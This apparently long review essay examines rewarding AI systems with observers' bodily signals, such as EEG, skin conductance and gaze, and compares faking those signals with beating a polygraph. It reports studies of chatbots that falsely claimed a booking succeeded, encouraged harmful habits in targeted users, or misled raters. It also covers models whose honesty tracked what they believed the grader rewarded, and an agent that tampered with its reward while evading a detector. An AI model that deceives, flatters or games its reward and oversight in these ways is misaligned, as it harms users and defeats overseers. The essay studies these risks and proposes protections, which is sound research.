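Harada and Oseki used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, an old language model, to write positive reviews. The more pairs they used, the more positive its writing became, even when it was continuing a negative review. One review began "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", and the trained model completed the question, answered "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the film. The designers had asked for positive text and the evaluation scored only that, so this counted as a success even though the review didn't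 make sense.

In VLFEEDBACK-EEG, people compared whole answers, which made it closer to ordinary chatbot training, but adding EEG did not improve on the reward models alone. This may be because extra signals help most when the reward model is weak. The model that gained most from predicted gaze was barely better than chance without it, and Harada and Oseki's decoder was trained on only a few hundred sentences.

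### Robots and cars

Kim, Shin and Lee trained a simulated robot arm with error-related potentials in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025). The arm had to pick up and move a red can without hitting four other objects. Part of its reward was one minus the probability, decoded from EEG, that an observer had noticed an error. The EEG came from a public dataset recorded while 12 people watched a real robot make mistakes. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so the simulation presumably determined when the arm had made an error and supplied a matching recorded response.

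In the last third of the 150 training attempts, the arm succeeded 39 percent of the time. An arm trained with a detailed, hand-designed reward succeeded 54 percent of the time, and one rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded. The decoder was right only 70 to 90 percent of the time for most people, and results varied widely between runs, but the recordings still clearly provided useful guidance.

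Kim and colleagues also say that the arm learned routes that people prefer, such as those that keep a safe distance from objects. However, no user judged the routes. This arm stayed somewhat closer to an ideal path than the arm that never succeeded, but its routes were no more efficient.

Giving the EEG more weight improved the arm's results, but giving the pulse too much weight made the car stop. This makes sense if the replayed responses followed the arm's actual errors, because rewarding the arm for avoiding those responses was then almost the same as rewarding it for doing the task. A live observer's responses would depend on what that person noticed and expected, so they might not match the arm's errors.

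The blood-flow study of 25 people, *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, gives an idea of how hard it would be to use live observers, though it didn't train an agent. In some sessions, people watched a program control a robot arm, a lunar lander or the bird in the game Flappy Bird, and the program sometimes played badly by design. Decoders told good play from bad with an average F1 score of 0.67 (F1 reflects both missed and false detections), where chance was 0.50. On people whose data wasn't used to train them, the decoders scored between 0.44 and 0.54. After the researchers adjusted them with a fifth of the new person's data, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57.

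The blood-flow signal also lags by five to seven seconds, so a reward based on it would arrive well after the move that caused it. Participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring", which is a problem for collecting hours of feedback.

For *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, researchers recorded EEG from 20 people when the vehicle in front of them braked suddenly. The P300 was larger when people had to brake than when they didn't have to react. The researchers then trained a model to predict from images of the road whether the P300 would be large, and it was right 82 percent of the time. They had split the recordings into training and test sets at random, not by person, so accuracy might be lower for new drivers.

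The researchers then used the model's predictions instead of live EEG to train a simulated car for 400 rounds. They also rewarded the car for staying one to two seconds behind the vehicle in front. For comparison, they trained another car on 2,000 human judgements about pairs of two-second driving clips, which took ten hours to collect. The car trained on predicted brain responses did better on every measure.

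This result is encouraging for using brain signals to identify moments that need attention. But the researchers interpret a larger P300 as a sign of greater mental effort, which isn't approval. A car rewarded only for large P300s could learn to get into emergencies, and one rewarded only for small P300s could learn to look for empty roads, so the rest of the reward matters a great deal.

### A live viewer in the loop

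*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture generator designed for people who can't speak or type. To test it, ten healthy volunteers each looked at pictures made from 130 written prompts and said whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 81 percent accuracy. The researchers had excluded pictures that people judged differently on a second look, which probably made the task easier.

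In use, the decoder estimates the probability that the viewer is satisfied with the picture they are looking at. If the probability is below 50 percent, a language model criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new picture. This continues until the decoder accepts a picture or the system reaches a limit. On average, users reported more satisfaction than in the baseline settings.

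The system searches, but this isn't reinforcement learning, because neither the generator nor the language model learns from the viewer. The search stops at the first picture the decoder accepts, whether or not the decoder is right. Suppose a viewer dislikes every picture, and the decoder wrongly accepts one in five. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of the first five pictures is 67 percent. Repeated attempts can therefore make a fairly accurate decoder unreliable without influencing the viewer.

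### Would anyone have noticed manipulation?

The table compares the experiments. "Nothing trained" means the researchers tested a decoder or reward model but didn't use it to train a policy.

| Experiment | Signal | Live person or learned model | Length of optimisation | Separate measure of success | Test for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and Kapoor | Pulse amplitude | Model of one driver | Ten runs per setting | Speed, distance, goals reached | No |
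| Jaques and colleagues | Facial expressions | Model of 28 people | One round, from 334 sketches | New people's preferences | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Error-related potentials | Recordings, and models of five people | Until the program won 32 games in a row | Games won | No |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Eye movements | Gaze predicted from text | Nothing trained | Preferences people had stated | No |
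| Harada and Oseki | EEG while reading | Decoder, with recordings of 12 people | Up to 3,640 pairs of sentences | None apart from positivity | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Error-related potentials | Recordings of 12 people | 150 attempts | Can delivered, collisions, route | No |
| *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* | Blood flow in the brain | 25 live people | Nothing trained | Known quality of play | No |
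| *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* | P300 | Model of 20 people | 400 rounds, repeated five times | Driving in new environments | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | EEG while viewing | Live viewer, fixed decoder | A limited number of rewrites | Reported satisfaction | No |
| VLFEEDBACK-EEG | EEG while comparing answers | Recordings of 21 people | Nothing trained | Stated preferences | No |

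Poole and Lee divide the problems that human feedback might help with into aptitude (whether a system can learn a task, and how quickly) and alignment (whether it learns to behave as people intended). The clearest successes are with aptitude. Bodily signals helped the car, the game-playing program and the robot arm when the task's own reward gave them little guidance. The sketches are the best evidence on alignment, because new people said they preferred them.

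Most of the experiments could not have shown whether an agent would learn to influence its observer, because no one was observing during training. A policy trained on a model of someone's pulse can exploit the model's errors, but it can't frighten or soothe the person. The systems also had few ways to influence anyone. A program that only steers a car or moves through a maze can't flatter the person watching or say anything else to them. A robot arm might reduce error signals by moving slowly and predictably enough to avoid surprising anyone, but only an experiment with live observers could show whether it would learn to do so.

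The separate measures of success could still reveal a policy that earned reward without doing its task, as they did with the car that barely moved. If that car had carried a live passenger and the policy had played soft music instead of driving, the same measures would have shown that the car wasn't getting anywhere, though not why the passenger's pulse had changed.

This is harder when the only separate measure is the observer's opinion. That opinion is a reasonable standard for a sketch of a cat or a picture made to order, because the purpose is to please the viewer. Advice about a sore knee needs a different standard, because someone could be pleased with it and still be badly served. None of these experiments trained a system on a task where that could happen.

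## Would a trained policy discover how to work on the observer?

A trained policy would probably discover how to work on the observer if this raised the reading more easily than doing the task well did, and if the policy tried it often enough during training. Nobody has tested this with a reward based on bodily signals. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on people's ratings and clicks, several of which learned to flatter or mislead people. However, one of the best-known results may be largely due to mistakes in the experiment.

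### How manipulation spreads without intention

Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's answers contain something alarming, such as a remark that knee pain can be a sign of bone cancer. These answers tend to produce larger skin conductance responses, which the training rewards, so one training step makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Now 15 percent of answers are alarming, and the next step raises the share again. This can happen even if the chatbot has no intention of frightening anyone and no concept of skin or fear.

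Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that anyone can recognise in the output itself, the equation is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, and ΔT is its change after one training step. For each output, s is the amount of the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies the output's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. In the example, s is 1 for an alarming answer and 0 for any other, and the covariance is 0.05, the rise from 10 to 15 percent.

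A trait can spread in this way even if it doesn't cause the reward. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only quality, and an unrelated trait became more common when it happened to go with quality and less common when it went with poor work. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers, whether or not the model followed the hint. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints influenced the model. Alarm has an advantage over such traits because it directly raises a skin conductance reading.

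Training can't make a behaviour more common if the policy never produces it, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A policy can therefore learn to manipulate the observer only if four conditions hold. It must be able to affect whatever causes the bodily response, it must produce the manipulative behaviour at least once, and the reading must respond to that behaviour. The behaviour must also use less of some limited resource, such as space in the answer or network capacity, than good work needs to raise the reading by the same amount.

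Like the men who practised in Rovner's polygraph experiment, a policy gets feedback after every attempt, but it can make far more attempts. Each run of the arithmetic experiment sampled 12,800 answers. A behaviour that appears in one answer out of 10,000 has a 72 percent chance of appearing at least once in a run. But one appearance changes its probability only slightly, so a rare behaviour usually has to appear many times before it becomes common.

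### A toy example

Suppose the chatbot has 10 units of effort to spend on an answer about a sore knee. A unit spent on quality raises the reading by 0.25, because the user is pleased to get good advice. A unit spent on arousal, by alarming or exciting the user, raises it by 0.6. If q is the effort spent on quality and a the effort spent on arousal, the reading is:

R = 0.25q + 0.6a

Putting everything into quality gives a reading of 2.5, and putting everything into arousal gives 6. Each unit moved from quality to arousal adds 0.35 to the reading, so mixtures fall in between. A policy that maximises the reading will therefore put nothing into quality, even though quality also raises the reading.

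The designer could limit how much arousal counts, or add a separate reward for doing the task well.

| Reward | Best use of 10 units | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 10 on arousal | 6.0 |
| Only the first 4 units of arousal count | 4 on arousal, 6 on quality | 3.9 |
| Extra task reward of 0.3 per unit of quality | 10 on arousal | 6.0 |
| Extra task reward of 0.5 per unit of quality | 10 on quality | 7.5 |

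The cap improves the advice but leaves some alarm in it. It also requires the designer to measure arousal separately from approval, which skin conductance can't do. Capping the whole reading at 2.5 wouldn't help much, because the policy could reach that level with about 4.2 units of arousal and no quality. The task reward works only if it adds more than 0.35 per unit of quality and measures the advice rather than the user's reaction to it.

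In practice, returns on effort usually diminish, which makes the result less extreme. If quality and arousal each raised the reading in proportion to the square root of the effort spent on them, the policy would put about 1.5 units of effort into quality and 8.5 into arousal.

Wang and Huang (2026) prove a more general result in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of a task, and its evaluation measures only some of them. If the evaluation influences the agent at all, the agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured aspects than the designer would want, and it generally puts in less. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about employees in 1991. For AI, Wang and Huang give the example of a reward model that leads to flattery because it gives users' satisfaction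 too much weight compared with accuracy.

The proof gives the direction of the error but not its size, which could be trivial. It also assumes that the agent has found the best use of its effort, which a real policy may never do. Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of tool combinations grows faster than designers can check them. Five tools make 10 pairs, and 20 tools make 190. A chatbot that could also choose music, pictures and the timing of its answers would have more ways to affect an observer than one that only wrote text.

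### Why a good proxy can stop working

A designer would probably check that the reading goes up with quality before using it as a reward. The toy policy could pass that check and still go wrong, as these six possible answers show.

| Stage | Effort on quality | Effort on arousal | Effort unused | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1.10 |
| Before training | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.60 |
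| Before training | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2.10 |
| During training | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.90 |
| During training | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4.95 |
| During training | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.00 |

Before training, the answers differ only in quality, so a better answer always gets a higher reading. At first, training can raise the reading by using effort that the policy had been wasting. Once no effort is wasted, the policy can increase arousal only by reducing quality, and the correlation between the reading and quality reverses, even though the sensor and the user's bodily responses to quality and arousal haven't changed.

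This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that a reward model may inaccurately score outputs unlike those it was trained on, as may have happened with the music generator tuned on alpha waves. They also point out that a single score combines many qualities, so a sound argument and a fabricated one can score the same.

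Reward hacking means raising the reward while doing worse at what the designer wants. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a proxy as misspecified if the policy that does best on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the best possible policy. The toy reading is misspecified, because maximising it produces no quality when 10 units were possible. But the definition concerns a policy that has fully maximised the proxy. A short training run on the same reading might stop at 6 units of quality and 4 of arousal, which would satisfy the designer.

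### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

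| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more correct. The models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people ran.

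Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The model received only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. In terms of the toy example, a unit of effort spent on being right earned almost no reward, so persuasion was the only way to earn more.

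Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose with it. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The choice of model or one of the other changes must therefore have mattered too, although they attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text.

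They didn't repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Their work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect. Wen's experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to win people over when good work is impossible, but it is weak evidence about training in which good work is rewarded.

### Flattery learned from users

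Carroll also co-led an experiment that did find manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main chatbot had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at first. It discovered the harmful behaviour through random variation in its answers, within a few rounds of training.

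In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip. Mixing in safety examples did little to prevent harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data.

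In another task, people with problems such as drug use asked for advice, and only 2 percent of them gave good ratings to answers that encouraged the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. Targeting was the better strategy because encouraging everyone would have lowered ratings overall. The descriptions of the targeted users included hints that they were gullible, but the effect persisted without those hints. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model.

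Simulated users may be easier to please than real ones, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. Meta ran a similar experiment with real users and a signal closer to an emotional response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a chatbot for answers likely to receive a heart emoji, which users give to about 0.1 percent of its messages. Before using this reward, they checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot and found that its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts.

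They then trained three versions. All had a weight of 0.7 on predicted helpfulness and 0.3 on predicted safety.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Predicted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | 28% more | Lower still |

Users gave more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, but the model didn't predict whether the chatbot's replies were helpful. Predicted safety fell in both versions trained for hearts. The chatbot became more bubbly and sometimes repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart when they ended a conversation happily, so the reward model had probably learned to associate farewells with hearts. Rewards for helpfulness and safety, and a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, limited these changes but didn't prevent them.

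OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

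The toy example suggests how a small added reward could shift a policy toward arousal. With a task reward of 0.4 per unit of quality, quality is worth 0.65 per unit, slightly more than arousal at 0.6. If a new signal adds 0.1 per unit of arousal, arousal becomes worth 0.7, and the best policy switches from all quality to all arousal. A real model would change more gradually, but an extra reward could still have a disproportionately large effect for its weight.

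OpenAI's tests of the update had looked good, and the users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its user forum, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A skin conductance response is even shorter-term feedback, since it follows an answer within seconds, before the user can try the advice.

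### When a model has beliefs about its grader

A policy can learn all these behaviours without knowing that anyone is scoring it. But some recent language models reason about the grader (the program that scores their outputs), which may give them another route to manipulation.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety group Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward rather than trying to please users.

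*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applied its method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task, and the paper reports how often the model broke that promise.

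| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would earn reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite a report from the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

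A model like this might not have to discover manipulation by chance. If it believed a skin sensor was scoring its answers, it could infer from what it had read about skin conductance that an alarming remark would raise its score. This is speculation, because the tests covered coding and honesty tasks and had no human observer to influence. They also used versions of o3 without safety training, which might behave differently from a released model.

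### What could keep a policy from finding it

Noise is one obstacle. Suppose an alarming remark raises the reading by a fifth of its standard deviation, which measures how much the reading normally varies. An experimenter would need about 400 answers with the remark and 400 without it to detect the effect reliably. If one answer in a thousand contains such a remark, it takes about 400,000 answers to collect 400 that do. At two answers a minute, a live observer would have to wear the sensor for more than 3,000 hours.

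Training can change a policy without the evidence an experimenter would need, so the policy might start to drift sooner. In a short training run, though, chance would probably matter more than the remark.

Noise also makes good work harder to learn. In the toy example, a unit of quality has less than half as much effect on the reading as a unit of arousal, so detecting that effect takes almost six times as many answers. A policy trained on a noisy reading may therefore learn very little, but if it learns anything, it will probably learn about arousal first.

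Manipulation that takes several steps is also harder to learn. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots to maximise ratings over conversations of up to ten steps, training was so unstable that the chatbots became no more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. A policy might therefore learn to put an alarming remark in one answer long before it learned to make a user dependent over several weeks. Williams and colleagues expect this limit to weaken as training methods improve.

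Another protection is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, such as the one in Donoso's formula for brain-based rewards. If training finds the best policy under this penalty, the probability of each output y for a request x is proportional to:

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the total reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers is manipulative, and each of these earns 2 points more than any non-manipulative answer. The share of manipulative answers then rises to about 0.7 percent if β is 1, and to about 75 percent if β is 0.25.

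The penalty applies equally to useful new behaviour, so a penalty strong enough to stop manipulation may also stop the policy from improving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the method needs a good starting model. It offers little protection if that model already flatters people.

### How a bodily reward compares with a rating

A bodily reading makes some of the conditions for manipulation easier to meet than a rating does, and others harder.

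| Condition | Why a bodily reading may make it easier | Why it may make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can affect the cause | Novelty and alarm act on the body directly | A believable lie can win a good rating without exciting anyone |
| The policy tries the behaviour | Ordinary answers already include alarming or surprising remarks | Few people wear sensors, so a policy gets fewer attempts with live observers |
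| The reading responds | A sensor can score every answer, while users gave hearts to one in a thousand | Readings are noisy, differ between people and fade with repetition |
| The behaviour is cheaper than good work | Sound and mediocre advice may produce nearly the same bodily response | Raters who can't check an answer may be just as easy to win over |

The difference in difficulty probably matters most for skin conductance. A rater can reward accurate advice if they have enough information to recognise it, but accuracy has no direct effect on sweat glands. Signals more closely tied to judgement, such as error-related potentials, may reflect accuracy better.

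Raters can also refuse to reward a trick. Someone who notices that a chatbot is trying to frighten them can give it a low rating, but they can't take back the response their skin has already produced, which is hard to withhold as well as hard to fake.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are difficult to target because a model usually has no information about them, while users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A person wearing a sensor while talking to a chatbot is in the same position as those users. If the designer also gave the policy live sensor readings as input, the policy could detect which remarks affected that person.

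The main obstacle for a policy trained on live observers is the number of readings it needs, and a reward model trained on recordings removes that obstacle. The policy could then learn to write whatever the reward model predicts will excite people. Some of those predictions would be wrong and lead only to odd answers, but from the accurate ones the policy would learn how to work on people before any live observer had read its answers.

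## Which polygraph findings carry over to training, and what protections do they support?

The polygraph findings carry over best to observers who fake approval to steer the training, because these observers would be doing much the same thing as a polygraph examinee. The findings carry over less well to a policy, which can affect a reading only through what the observer sees, hears or does. Together with a few experiments on trained systems, they support several protections, such as checking the policy with sensors and observers not used in its training. Nobody seems to have tested these protections on a policy rewarded for a live person's bodily responses.

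### An observer who fakes approval

Observers can have their own reasons to steer a policy. A paid rater might favour short answers because they are quicker to read, and an activist might want a chatbot to take one side in a dispute. Anyone can steer it this way with a thumbs-up button. A bodily signal seems harder to fake, and Kim and colleagues describe error-related potentials as "automatically and involuntarily generated".

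But about half of the guilty volunteers who had expert coaching passed a polygraph test, and a dishonest observer's task is very similar. The volunteers added a bodily response at the comparison questions, and the observer would add one after the answers they want to promote, often measured by the same kinds of sensor. The observer's task may even be easier, because no examiner has chosen the material to catch them out.

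The faked readings also have to change the policy. Suppose readings from ten observers average 0.50 for one style of answer and 0.53 for another. If one observer adds 0.5 to all their readings for the first style, its average rises to 0.55, and training now favours it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a similar problem with stated preferences and proves that raters can gain by misreporting under two existing methods for learning from people who disagree. With one of those methods, a single strategic rater can in the worst case leave the policy with almost no value to the group, even when the designer has plenty of data.

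A researcher could test faking directly by offering a random half of the observers a bonus if the policy learns a harmless habit, such as ending its answers with a question. The researcher would coach only some of those observers in faking. If the polygraph results carry over, the habit should appear mainly in policies trained on the coached observers.

Observers may also change their readings without meaning to. *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity*, a chapter from a 1983 review by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes an experiment in which some people saw the examiner switch the polygraph off while a second machine secretly kept recording. People who knew they were being recorded responded more strongly to the relevant questions. An observer who knows that their sweat readings are used to train a chatbot may likewise respond differently from an ordinary user.

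The polygraph experiments provide only indirect evidence about policies, so each finding needs a separate test for them.

### Accuracy under pressure

The National Research Council's accuracy figures describe people with no training in countermeasures. Similarly, an approval decoder's accuracy is measured on recordings made before any policy has trained against it. The decoder will probably be less accurate on answers from a policy that has learned to raise the decoder's output. The evidence that accuracy drops is strong for people who alter their own readings, but only suggestive for policies. The music generator greatly raised its predicted reward without detectably improving listeners' alpha waves, but the listening test was very small.

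In the 1988 experiments by Honts and colleagues, guilty people had a reason to change the readings, but their improvised attempts didn't help them. A decoder might therefore look reliable early in training and fail later, once the policy has learned an effective way to change the readings.

To check this, researchers could save copies of the policy at several stages of training and show each copy's answers to new observers. They would then compare the decoder's output with separate judgements of the answers, such as a doctor's assessment of advice about a sore knee.

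### Raising a response or preventing one

Polygraph examinees have had the most success by adding responses, but few researchers have tested whether examinees can reduce them. An observer should therefore find it easier to fake approval when approval means a larger bodily response than when it means a smaller one. This prediction has moderate support, since the pattern partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study.

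The same prediction doesn't hold for a policy, because a policy can avoid doing anything that provokes a response, while a suspect can't stop the examiner from asking about the robbery. The simulated car kept predicted stress low by barely moving. A policy rewarded for low readings may learn to do very little, and one rewarded for high readings may learn to alarm people.

Researchers could train two copies of a robot's policy with live observers, rewarding one for increasing the observers' skin conductance responses and the other for reducing them. Measuring task performance separately would show which copy went wrong sooner, and how.

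### Changing the baseline

Like most polygraph scores, a bodily reward is often a difference between two measurements, so a policy could raise it by lowering the baseline. *Sensory Habituation as a Shared Mechanism for Sensory Over-Responsivity and Obsessive–Compulsive Symptoms*, for example, subtracts a baseline, the average skin conductance in the two seconds before a stimulus, from the peaks that follow.

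Suppose a chatbot's answer brings an observer's skin conductance to 0.8 units. If the baseline was 0.5, the reward is the difference, 0.3. If the chatbot first lowered the baseline to 0.2 with a soothing introduction, the reward for the same answer doubles to 0.6.

| Before the answer | Peak | Baseline just before the answer | Score | Baseline from the start of the session | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
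| Ordinary introduction | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Soothing introduction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The arithmetic is certain, but the example assumes that the answer brings skin conductance to the same peak from either baseline. If the answer always adds 0.3, the peak after the soothing introduction is only 0.5, and the trick gains nothing. This prediction therefore has moderate support. An experimenter could settle the question by putting randomly chosen introductions before identical answers and recording both the baseline and the peak.

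As the table shows, a baseline recorded before the policy does anything removes the advantage. But skin conductance drifts during a session, for instance as the room gets warmer, and after an hour the drift could be larger than the response. The designer could instead choose a neutral screen to show before each answer and record the baseline then. This takes more of the observer's time, and the policy's previous answer could still affect the baseline unless the designer leaves a long gap. Neither method stops a policy from raising the peak with an alarming remark.

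### Feedback and practice

The evidence that feedback helps people beat a polygraph is weaker than it first appears. In Rovner's experiment, practice with feedback lowered accuracy from 95 to 71 percent, counting only tests that gave a clear verdict. But three of the six errors were innocent men who failed, and the practice was meant to help people pass.

Barland (1997), in *Research in Electrodermal Biofeedback with Stimulus Tests*, asked 20 people to hide which number they had picked. Half of them heard a sound that followed changes in their skin resistance. The examiner identified the number in 17 of 20 tests in both groups. Barland also describes a 1981 experiment by Stern and colleagues in which such feedback made people's choices easier to detect. People chose one of five geometric figures, and skin conductance revealed the choice 69 percent of the time with feedback and 31 percent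 without it.

Barland let people hear how their bodies were responding but didn't teach anyone a countermeasure. Feedback may help only people who already have a technique to improve. An observer who can see their own readings might therefore learn to fake approval better, but the evidence is weak. A designer can easily avoid this risk by hiding the readings. Researchers could measure the risk by teaching all the observers the same technique, then randomly varying how many practice sessions they get and whether they see their readings.

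The better evidence about policies comes from chatbots that were trained on ratings and heart reactions and learned to win approval in ways their designers didn't want. This is fairly strong evidence that a policy can learn from feedback to influence people, but the claim is untested for bodily signals. Comparing policies after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 live readings would show how much feedback a policy needs to learn this.

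### Watching for tricks

Polygraph examiners are bad at spotting countermeasures by eye, but a sensor designed to catch a particular trick can help. *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity* reports an experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher in which 78 percent of people using physical countermeasures escaped detection. Examiners with a separate recording of muscle activity noticed the countermeasures 80 percent of the time. The National Research Council later reported that it knew of no studies in which examiners systematically tried to detect and deter countermeasures, so it is unclear how long the sensor's advantage would last.

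An experiment with trained systems suggests that it could disappear. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) built a virtual world in which an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could earn more reward either by collecting apples or by pushing the blocks to tamper with the stored value.

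Uesato and colleagues trained a detector on examples of tampering and of honest play. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had learned to tamper with no detector in place. They then trained a new agent with the detector switched on, penalising suspected tampering and ending the episode when the detector put the probability of tampering above 50 percent. This agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

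A detector will therefore probably become less reliable if the designer uses it to penalise the policy during training. This prediction has better support than the others about policies because the evidence comes from a learning system, though one with no human observer. Researchers could repeat the test with a detector for alarming or flattering answers. They would train one policy with the penalty and one without, then ask people unfamiliar with either policy to check both for manipulation.

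### Where the comparison fails

Physical countermeasures, such as tensing muscles, seem to work best for polygraph examinees, but a policy can't tense the observer's muscles. We therefore can't infer how often a policy would succeed from the success rate of coached volunteers.

People also respond less to a repeated stimulus. In *Novelty detection and orienting*, skin conductance responses fell almost exponentially over six repetitions. So a policy that kept using the same tactic would get weaker responses, but *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures* found that the response recovered when the stimulus changed. Responses were also larger when the stimuli were further apart in time. A chatbot that controls the timing might therefore learn to pause before answering.

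An examinee who uses a countermeasure wants it to work, whereas an observer who notices a chatbot trying to frighten them may complain or take off the sensor. Such objections could be a valuable protection if observers are free to make them and designers act on them. They won't help with tricks that observers enjoy or don't notice, and paid raters may keep quiet if they expect to lose work for complaining.

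A policy in training has an advantage over a person taking a polygraph because it gets many attempts and benefits from any increase in the average reading. A trick that works one time in ten would be nearly useless to a thief who has one test to pass, but training could still lead the policy to use it more often.

### Limiting what the reading can add

A designer can add the reading to the task reward with a small weight. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) did this with a robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. The decoded brain signals sped up its learning, and with some weights the arm succeeded more often than with the task reward alone. The simulated car also learned best with a mixture of rewards.

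The right weight depends on how much a trick can gain. Suppose a manipulative answer scores 0.2 less on the task than an honest one but raises the reading by 3. With a weight of w on the reading, manipulation pays if:

3w > 0.2

The manipulative answer therefore scores higher at any weight above about 0.067. The designer can't know in advance how far a policy might raise the reading, but can limit the reading to a range from 0 to 1. Manipulation can then add at most 1 to the reading, so the manipulative answer scores lower at any weight below 0.2.

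This limit also removes differences between good answers that all reach the top of the range. More importantly, it works only if the task reward is lower for the manipulative answer. It is easy to score a robot that misses its target, but much harder to score advice about a knee. Without a good task reward, even a small weight can change behaviour, as Meta's experiment with hearts showed.

### Asking observers what they think

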